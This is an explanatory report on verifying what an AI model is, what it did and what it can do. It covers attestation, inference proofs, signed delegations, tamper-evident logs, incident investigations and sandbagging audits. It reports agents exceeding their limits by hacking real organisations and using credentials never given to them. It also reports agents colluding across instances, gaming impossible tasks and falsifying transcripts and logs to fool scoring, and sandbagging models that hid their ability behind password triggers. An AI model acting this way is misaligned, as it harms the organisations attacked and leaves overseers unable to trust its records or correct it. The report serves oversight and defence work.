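Attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware or software about what is running, can connect the committed file to the computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the necessary hardware. The manufacturer builds into each chip a secret key that the chip's owner cannot read. When the chip starts, secure boot allows only approved system software to load. That software can then hash the program and weights it loads and sign the result with the secret key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the committed ones.

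A related feature, Confidential Computing, encrypts data so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. It could let a verifier run test questions on M without revealing the questions to the developer or the weights to the verifier. The UK AI Security Institute has tried out safety evaluations of this sort with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools.

Secure mode does not slow a model much. Cai and colleagues tested a small model on one Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres. Secure mode reduced the number of words it produced per second by about 3% when it handled 64 requests at once, and by 15% when it handled one at a time. A company could therefore plausibly attest to everything M does.

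The main drawback is that the verifier has to trust the manufacturer instead of the developer, and must also believe that the chip can resist tampering by its owner, who may have it in a locked building for years. Baker and colleagues see reasons to expect that attackers could break current versions. This matters a great deal if the developer is a hostile state, but it may not matter much to a customer who suspects a provider of cutting corners, since few providers would attack their own chips to save a little money.

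### Proving that the model wrote a reply

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The developer commits to M's weights, then attaches a proof to a reply showing that those weights produce it from the given prompt. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without learning the weights.

A verifier can check a huge calculation without repeating it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that AB = C, where each table has n rows and n columns. Multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes about n³ steps. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and check whether A(Br) = Cr, which takes about n² steps. If C is wrong anywhere, and the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p, the check will detect the error with probability at least 1 − 1/p. With p around two billion, one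 check is nearly conclusive. Real proof systems apply more elaborate random checks to every layer of the model and combine them so that the verifier doesn't need the tables.

Until recently, this was far too slow to be practical for large models. According to *DiFR* (2025), a well-known system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, plus 986 seconds to make the commitment. In November 2026, Anthropic and several partners released FlashProve. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word).

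Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. Making the commitment takes about 39 minutes, once per model. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Overall, proving took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time (time on the chips that run AI models) as normal processing. At that rate a company could not prove everything M does, but it could record M's replies and prove the ones that a verifier picks afterwards. Proving 1% of them would be expensive but possible, adding roughly 70% to 95% to the computing bill.

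Other limits are more serious. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, but an agent like M may process far more in a single coding task. FlashProve also requires a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary models round numbers differently on different machines. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that the researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary processing with the whole-number version's preferred words, and none matched all the way through. M's developer would therefore have to run the whole-number version in its daily work to use such proofs.

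*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) makes different compromises. Its system takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6.4 cents to prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights, and it can handle 16,384 tokens. Unlike FlashProve, it also proves that the provider chose words at random as promised and did not cut the reply short. But its whole-number version of the model chooses the same most likely word as the original in only 86.3% of positions. The proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Solberg works for the company MoonMath.ai and is comparing his own system with a rival's, but he is frank about where FlashProve is better.

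If exact proofs take too much computation, a developer can commit to a record of all the intermediate numbers in a calculation and then reveal a sample of them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that this commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM to prove a calculation by a model with 7 billion weights. But a sample gives weaker assurance than a proof of the whole calculation.

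With all of these systems, the verifier still has to trust some software. FlashProve's designers used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to establish that their protocol is sound, but Help Net Security reports that they don't promise that the code that runs exactly matches the protocol. A proof also covers only the reply that comes with it, so even if M's developer supplies proofs for a thousand replies, a different model could have written the next one if it has no proof.

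### Checking the history of a model

A verifier can know which weights a developer is running without knowing how the developer trained them. The verifier may want to know whether M's training data included instructions for making weapons, or whether the developer trained M on the tests the verifier is about to use. The developer can supply a list of the data, but the list may be false.

Ideally the developer would prove in zero knowledge that its training run happened as described. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is impractical. An earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a fairly small image-recognition model, and training a large language model takes a great many steps. The paper proposes proving the finished model's test score instead. The developer commits to the final weights before the auditor chooses the test questions,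 so it can't adjust the model to fit them. It then proves what score those weights achieve. For a model with 13 billion weights, the operations measured took 131 seconds to prove. This method could show that a test score belongs to M, but not what data M was trained on.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes methods, called proof-of-training-data, that a verifier can use to check a model's training history. The developer gives the verifier a transcript of the run, which includes the data, the code, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals. The developer must use a hash of the whole dataset to generate both the random starting weights and the random order of the data. This stops the developer from starting with the finished weights and inventing a history that leads to them, because changing even one document would change the starting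 weights and the data order.

The verifier then looks for signs that the transcript is false. Models briefly do better on text they have just seen, so each checkpoint should do unusually well on the data that the developer says came immediately before it. It won't if the developer made up the checkpoint or skipped much of the data. A sudden jump in the weights is also suspicious, because it may mean the developer joined the beginning of one run to the end of another. In experiments with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, these checks exposed several kinds of forgery, and the new ones took only 1.3% as much computing as the training run.

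If the developer trained on extra data and left it out of the transcript, the verifier doesn't know which text to test for. It has to take a checkpoint, repeat the next segment of training with the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues could detect added data this way, but repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so a verifier can realistically repeat only a sample of the segments.

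Suppose the verifier receives M's complete transcript and repeats each segment with a probability of 1%. If the developer altered one segment, the verifier has a 1% chance of catching it. The chance of catching at least one altered segment rises to about 50% if the developer altered 69, and to about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) if it altered 300. Random checks are therefore likely to catch a developer that used a large undeclared dataset, but very unlikely to catch one that added a few examples to a single segment. For a 95% chance of catching a single altered segment, the verifier would have to repeat 95% of the run.

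The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, including M's. The model generates much of the data during training, so the developer can't fix that data in advance. A verifier can still read the transcripts and scores from that stage, as Apollo Research plans to do at OpenAI, but without the method's protection against a forged record.

### Why two honest runs differ

The calculation above assumes that repeating an altered segment always reveals the alteration. In practice, repeating even an unaltered segment gives slightly different weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the answer. If a machine keeps four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1,001. A GPU adds a great many numbers, and the order can depend on the hardware and on how engineers divided the work.

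*Hawkeye* (2026) includes an example in which the same calculation gives 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. Such small differences can grow during training. In brief tests for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two runs with the same starting model and random seed agreed for the first two steps and diverged at the third.

A verifier must therefore allow some difference between the checkpoint it gets by repeating a segment and the one the developer reported. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the two by the distance the weights moved during the segment, and accept the segment if the ratio is small enough. A stricter limit can catch smaller dishonest changes, but it may also reject segments that honest developers reported correctly. If the limit lets half of the altered segments pass, the chance of catching at least one of 300 falls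 from 95% to about 78%.

Engineers can remove the differences by fixing the order of the calculations. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that one such fix reduces the speed of the main multiplications by about 20%. It also describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a recent Chinese model, as fully deterministic, meaning the same run gives the same bits every time. If so, at least one leading developer could already offer training runs that can be repeated exactly.

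The verifier may not own the same chips, but this is becoming less of a problem too. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results from three generations of chips for one important type of calculation. If such methods are extended to whole training runs, a verifier could require an exact match, which would leave no room for small changes, at least in the segments it repeats.

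### Checking an agreement between states

Governments might one day agree to test every powerful model before using it, or to halt a dangerous training run. Each would want evidence that the others were complying. Baker and colleagues, whose working paper draws on 18 expert interviews, describe a verification process that starts with each state reporting its large AI data centres and what it used them for. The verifier would then have to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there were no secret ones.

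Suppose a state declares a data centre with 10,000 chips and says that it spent three months training one model there. Inspectors could repeat parts of the training on a small cluster that both sides trust. Security features in the chips could report what ran on them, and devices on the cables between chips could show whether the traffic fits the declared job. Power meters offer a cruder check. If the declared job would keep 7,000 chips busy and the meters suggest that all 10,000 were busy, the state has to explain how it used the other 3,000.

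Detecting secret data centres requires other methods. Inspectors could trace chips to check that none had gone to an undeclared site, and intelligence agencies could look for hidden ones. Whistleblowers and interviews could reveal any kind of cheating, though this depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues list six largely independent layers of verification: chip features, network devices, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence.

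A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest point. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of secret data centres, the state will build a secret data centre and have about a 30% chance of being caught. Several layers should therefore cover each of the four points, according to Baker and colleagues. The methods that rely on people could start soon, but Baker and colleagues think states will probably be able to evade the technical ones until researchers have done much more work on them.

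Even a complete verification system would miss small operations. Baker and colleagues focus on uses of thousands of advanced chips over several months. A group that stole M's weights could run a few copies on far fewer chips. Few people would need to know, so a whistleblower would be unlikely, and the power use could fall within the meters' margin of error. Devices on the cables and features inside the chips might catch some of this, but only on chips that have them. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale use of an advanced model might still be dangerous. Because better chips and more efficient algorithms will let cheats do more with less hardware, Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences, not as a permanent barrier. The system would not cover states and developers outside the agreement.

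### What a proven identity leaves open

Suppose that, for M, the hashes match, the chips attest to the right program, and every repeated segment of training leads to the right checkpoint. That would establish which model the company is running and how the company trained it. It would leave claim 4 open, because a model with hidden harmful aims can also match its hash, and its developer can produce a valid proof for every reply it writes. Even a verified training recipe doesn't settle how a model will behave. As the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* indicates, models trained with the same recipe can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

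## Checking what an AI agent was allowed to do and what it did

Once a verifier knows that the company is running the model it tested, it can check claim 2, that M acts within the authority people have given it and that the company's records capture its actions. The verifier has to find out what people permitted and what M did, then compare the two. Permission is easier to check, at least in principle, because people can write it down and sign it before M acts. The record of M's actions comes from machines that M may be able to access, and in the summer of 2026 investigators discovered how much trouble this can cause.

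### Identifying the agent

A developer may run thousands of copies of M at once. They all have the same weights and therefore the same hash, so the hash can't show a verifier which copy opened a particular server. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan (2024) proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. He compares these to aircraft identifiers, which pick out one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about others of the same type. He thinks identifiers are most worthwhile for systems that can affect the world a great deal, for instance by making payments or contacting people.

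An identifier is of little use if any agent can claim it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) therefore calls for cryptographic protection against impersonation. It leaves several questions open, including when an identifier should reveal the user's identity and how to stop attackers from using identifiers to target particular agents.

When agents name themselves, investigators can misread their messages, as happened after the Hugging Face attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators first took "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages to mean a phase of some project. They did not learn that it was an agent's name until their third visit to OpenAI. Two agents used versions of the name, and one of them was organising much of the work.

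The verifier also needs to know whom an agent is acting for. A delegation is a recorded grant of authority from a person or organisation to an AI agent. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), an outsider should be able to confirm from this record that they are dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action. Delegation can use much the same technology that already lets a calendar app read someone's appointments, but agents need more careful limits because they can do much more.

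### Following one purchase

Delegations rely on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to produce a signature and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Suppose an engineer at M's developer asks M to buy a hard drive for no more than $200 by Friday evening. Her company account signs a delegation that specifies this instance of M, the type of goods, the price limit and the expiry time.

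Her signature proves that someone who controlled her key approved these terms and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't prove that she read them carefully or is entitled to spend the company's money. To check that she is entitled, a verifier would need another signed grant, from the company to the engineer.

M passes the job to a sub-agent, which it starts for this one task. M signs a narrower delegation that lets the sub-agent spend up to $180 at one named shop within the next hour, and attaches the engineer's original delegation. M's signature proves that whoever held M's key passed on this much authority, and anyone can check that it falls within what the engineer granted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes credentials that enforce this limit cryptographically, so that no agent further down the chain can widen its own permissions.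 If instructions on a malicious web page lead the sub-agent to try to buy a $900 laptop, it will have no valid permission for the purchase. They could still lead it to buy a useless $180 drive, since that is within its spending limit.

The sub-agent then signs an order for one drive at $165, to be delivered to the company's office. The signature proves that the holder of the sub-agent's key placed exactly that order. The shop checks the three signatures, the price limits and the expiry times, then signs a receipt, which proves that it accepted the order on those terms. The shop also keeps a copy that neither M nor the company can change, in case anyone later disputes what happened.

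Even if every signature is valid, M could overspend by authorizing two sub-agents to spend $180 each at different shops. Each permission is within the engineer's $200 limit, but together they allow $360, and neither shop can see the other's order. Preventing this requires someone to keep a running total. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes one system, Bounded Agents, that tracks a session's budget and history and rejects forbidden combinations of actions.

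Revocation, or withdrawing a permission early, also takes some work, because if the engineer changes her mind on Wednesday, her signature on the delegation remains mathematically valid until Friday. The shop could ask the company's server whether the permission still stands, or the company could issue permissions that last an hour and renew them as needed. A shop that doesn't ask might then honour a cancelled permission for up to an hour. Revocation is harder when an agent serves several people, because the engineer's cancellation should not block an order that the same sub-agent is placing for a colleague. A scheme called VERA records the delegations as a network and removes only the cancelled link, so a shared agent remains usable as long as another valid chain of permission leads to it.

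All of these signatures prove control of a key, and keys can be stolen. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its model Claude Mythos 5 obtained a security company's credentials and used them to enter that company's database. The credentials were genuine, but the company had never given them to Claude. Attestation can help by tying a key to a particular program on a particular machine.

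### Permissions that nobody wrote down

Standards for delegating authority to agents are still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to apply existing identity standards to agents. The draft consists largely of questions, including how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need, and how an agent can prove that it has authority for a specific action.

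*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo et al., 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. The proposed project covers agents within an organisation and, for now, leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. It would therefore help the engineer's company more than the shop, which is dealing with a stranger's agent.

The law is unsettled too. *AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covers a delegation from start to finish, and no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate. A verifier might therefore prove that M's sub-agents overspent without being able to establish who is liable.

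Anthropic's incidents raised a more basic problem, because the written instructions did not set the limits that a verifier would want to check. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides secret information on a practice machine and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic, none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Most people would understand that permission to attack a practice target doesn't extend to a real company, but a verifier could not have pointed to a written rule that the models broke.

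One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic later reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. Clearer instructions would probably have reduced the harm, at least for that model.

A verifier can't safely infer what M was authorised to do from its access settings, because the company may not have blocked everything it didn't want M to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had permitted the model to use the internet, but not to do everything that internet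 access made possible.

### A log that the agent cannot rewrite

To check what an agent did, a verifier starts with the company's log. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 200, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 201. The forger can update the stored hash, but that changes the hash of entry 201, so every later entry has to be updated too. Someone who controls the whole log could do this, so the company should send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. If it does so every hour, a forger can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without being caught.

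This protects entries only after the log has accepted them. If an agent can make the logging software record a false command, the hash chain will preserve the false entry. *The agents used better integrity primitives*, a forum post about the Hugging Face attack, therefore proposes that the program that carries out the agent's commands sign each record with a key the agent doesn't hold. The post also recommends reliable timestamps and logs that survive a machine reset.

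OpenAI had no such system in July 2026, when it was testing agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would check the transcripts of their work for cheating, so they tried to falsify the transcripts.

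They partly succeeded. METR estimates that more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed contained deliberately falsified records, in which the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. All the examples it found were small tests and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the same inquiry, adds that agents modified some action logs they could reach, but that OpenAI did not use those logs to produce the transcripts.

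METR found no larger deception. It reasons that if agents had managed to erase all trace of their actions, they would probably have made some partly successful attempts first, and it saw none. This is a fair argument, but it depends on the partial attempts leaving traces. METR acknowledges that sufficiently ambitious tampering might not be detectable from a transcript.

Most transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because machines had reset. Individual actions had no timestamps, so METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, and has said that by 19 July agents had gained administrator permissions on a cluster that ran the service. METR thinks the agents probably did not alter the messages, but it can't rule this out. If an outsider had been holding regular hashes of the board, METR could have checked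 the earlier messages against them.

In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe their AI systems as security-critical infrastructure. For M, this would mean protecting the log at least as carefully as the cluster, because a verifier who can't rely on the log will struggle to establish what happened on the cluster.

### Records held by the systems acted upon

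The organisation an agent interacts with may have its own record of what the agent did. In the purchase, the shop has its copy of the order. In the July attack, Hugging Face had a forensic record of roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. Access to OpenAI's logs would not have helped a verifier much during that week unless the verifier had thought to look for an attack.

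Comparing OpenAI's transcripts with Hugging Face's records can reveal gaps in both. A verifier could take each of the 17,600 actions and look for a transcript in which an agent performed it. An action without a match might mean that a transcript was missing or false, or that somebody else was attacking Hugging Face at the same time. The verifier could also check whether the actions in the transcripts appear in Hugging Face's records.

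METR similarly compared two sets of records from OpenAI. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection of transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, the collection captured a bit over 90% of that activity.

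These figures are reassuring, but they cover only activity on the board. OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching for mentions of the board's address, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both records. METR found agents communicating elsewhere, but judged the amount to be small.

An outside record is also of little use if nobody examines it. Anthropic tried to notify the organisations that its models had broken into, and the two it could reach had not noticed the incidents, which were revealed by Anthropic's own transcripts. A verifier should therefore try to obtain both the outside records and the developer's transcripts.

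### Anthropic's search for other incidents

Anthropic began reviewing its own records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. It began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The incidents involved six runs. In one, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

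The review relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these runs in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. They included a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had happened in January, seven months before the company learned of it. A rule requiring companies to report incidents promptly would have revealed this one sooner only if it had also required them to search for incidents.

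Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also help estimate how many incidents both searches missed. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and count the marked fish in it. If the second catch includes half of the marked fish, it probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

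Applied to incidents, the method compares two searches of the same records. Suppose the first search finds six incidents and the second finds five, with three in common. The second search found three of the first search's six, so it seems to catch about half of what is there. Its five incidents are then about half of the total, which comes to ten. The two searches have found eight different incidents between them, so about two are still missing. In general, if the searches find n₁ and n₂ incidents and m of these are the same, the estimate is

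N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and the later search found those three plus one more. The formula gives a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that no incidents are missing, but the numbers are far too small to support much confidence. A search that catches only 37% of incidents would still find all three July incidents about one time in twenty. If the later search caught only 37%, its four incidents would suggest a total of about eleven.

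The formula also assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that an incident the first search missed is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. Anthropic's searches were not independent. Both relied on AI to read transcripts, and the people who designed the larger search already knew about the four incidents and had a strong reason to make sure it would find them.

If both searches tend to miss the same incidents, the estimate will be too low. For example, there might be ten incidents. In four, the model openly discusses attacking a real company. In the other six, it argues so convincingly that everything is a simulation that an AI reader believes it. If both searches find the first four and miss the other six, the formula gives 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, and the perfect agreement between the searches looks like strong evidence that they found everything.

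Anthropic's tests of new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event show that this could happen. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The large search did catch that incident, so it does not have exactly the same weakness, but the count of four is still best read as a minimum.

Some evidence suggests that the true number is close to four. All the known incidents came from exercises built by the same outside partner, which is consistent with the problem being confined to one faulty arrangement. A search with different weaknesses, such as one that used network records or another company's model, would provide better evidence. Anthropic could also plant invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many its search found. This would directly measure the share of incidents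 the search catches, but only for the kinds that someone thought to invent.

### What an investigation should establish

By July 2026, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents at AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. That month, it set out what a thorough investigation of a serious incident should establish. According to The Decoder, investigators should find out which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were running, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They should also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances.

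METR also wants investigators to try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, find out whether it emerged suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address its causes. Besides having the logs, investigators would need to run the models themselves, recreate the situation, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

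Its inquiry with Redwood Research into the Hugging Face attack was of the narrower kind. The investigators established that an internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for most or all of the rest. They traced how the agents divided the work and concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scoring program worked.

They could say little about causes because they could not test the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated. Their agreement covered events only up to 13 July and excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and their use of similar message boards during training since May. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's plans for fixing them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers a longer period, and the company hired advisers, including the security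 firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but METR did not check that report.

Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the transcripts for the investigators, and other copies had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. A different company's model would have been a safer choice for at least some of this work.

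Anthropic has agreed to a broader inquiry into its four incidents. METR will have eight weeks, which the two organizations can agree to extend. It will also have wide-ranging access to transcripts, including some from outside the periods when the incidents occurred. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

### Actions without motives

Anthropic has changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It based this on the models' written reasoning. It now thinks that this evidence alone did not justify such strong claims about the models' beliefs, and that the incidents did involve misalignment.

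The record of what the models did was the same in both accounts. Anthropic changed its mind partly because of new experiments, in which it restarted models from points in the transcripts and altered the evidence they saw. When Anthropic made the signs of a real environment clearer, Claude Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic had to run the model again to learn what it would have done with better information, because a log could show only what it did and wrote.

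Even a perfect record of authorised actions may hide a serious problem. Suppose a verifier fully confirms claim 2, and M's log includes its approval of a change to the company's monitoring software. The change contains a flaw that stops the monitor from seeing certain commands. M had permission to approve code, the signatures are valid, and an independent copy of the log matches the company's. The verifier can establish exactly when M approved the change and on whose authority, but not whether M overlooked the flaw or wanted it, because the log entry would be the same in either case.

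## Measuring dangerous capabilities

The company's log may show that M has never copied itself to an outside computer, but not whether M could. Claim 3 is that M lacks this ability. To check it, a verifier has to ask M to try in a safe environment and make sure that M really is trying.

### How evaluators build a test

Evaluators start with a threat model, which is an account of how the harm would happen. To copy itself out of the company, for example, M would have to get hold of its own weights, move a very large file past the company's network security, find computers elsewhere, start a copy there and keep it running. Evaluators turn these steps into tasks. To keep M from practising on the real internet, they build a mock cluster and a mock hosting company and see how far it gets. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot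 do* that evaluators can test only for threats they have thought of. A model that learned from more data than a human could read in a lifetime may find a route they missed.

Next comes a human baseline, because a score of 40% means little without some idea of how hard the tasks are. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. If h is the horizon, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is roughly

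p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes. Which figure matters depends on the threat. A manager who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs it to succeed nearly every time, whereas a model that can escape on one attempt in ten is already a serious problem.

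Then the evaluators work on elicitation. They remove the model's refusals, try different instructions, allow repeated attempts, and perhaps fine-tune the model on similar tasks. They also improve the scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and keep track of a long task. If this work is careless, a capable model can get the same low score as one that lacks the capability.

Finally, someone has to decide which results would call for stronger safeguards. Companies do this by setting capability thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1, which concerns making known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones. Anthropic did not decide this from a single score. It had found weaknesses in an earlier model that it considered disqualifying for CB-2, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several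 of them. A verifier would therefore need to check whether the weaknesses are real and whether they would stop someone from making a weapon.

### What a failed attempt leaves open

A success in the mock cluster would disprove claim 3, but a failure would be much weaker evidence for it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers have found the full extent of its capabilities.

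Their main example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common type of programming error. At first it exploited 5% of them. Then a project called Naptime gave the model better scaffolding without changing its weights, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Anyone who had relied on the first figure would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

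A developer can reply that engineers often support claims of inability by testing hard and leaving a margin. Suppose escaping would take a skilled engineer 40 hours, and M still fails most two-hour pieces of the job after fine-tuning and with the best scaffolding anyone can build. A future technique might let M handle pieces two or four times as long, but one that got M to 40 hours would have to be remarkable. The claim that M can't escape then rests on both its failures and the size of the gap, and an explanation of why M fails would strengthen the claim further.

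Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this argument for misuse, where evaluators need only get more out of a model than an attacker could. Evaluators have advantages, such as access to versions without safety training, but they lose these advantages if the attacker steals the weights, and they may never match a hostile state. Barnett and Thiergart think the argument fails for a model acting on its own, because a misaligned model may make better use of its abilities than any evaluator can. They also doubt that easier skills always arrive before dangerous ones, since one improvement in training could produce both together. This objection weakens predictions about M's successors more than claims about M today, because the verifier can test M's easier skills directly.

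The reply seems right when the gap is very large. But the gap between 5% and 71% would have looked large enough too, and there is no agreed way to decide how large a gap is enough. Barnett and Thiergart's earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), sensibly suggests that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that development should stop if they can't.

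### Catching a model that underperforms on purpose

All of this assumes that M tries its best. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether evaluators would notice if a model held back.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Three were honest and two were sandbaggers, which performed worse unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the red team prove that the sandbaggers still had the ability. One sandbagger, Cedar, had 70 billion weights and imitated the answers of an 8-billion-weight model across many tests. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its "password" was a change in the indentation of the text describing its tools. The red team also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead investigators.

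A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. At first it could not train the models. It read transcripts with the help of AI tools, tried prompts that might raise a sandbagger's score, and used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified only Oak correctly. It flagged all three honest models and declared Cedar, a sandbagger, the only one fit to deploy.

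The blue team raised a false alarm over Yew, an honest model. Yew was a copy of a small model the team already trusted, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked bigger. The team expected more from a model that size and took its ordinary mistakes for deceit. Prompts didn't help much, since even irrelevant ones raised some honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'. The probes did point to Cedar, but the double negatives also triggered them on an honest model, Baobab, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

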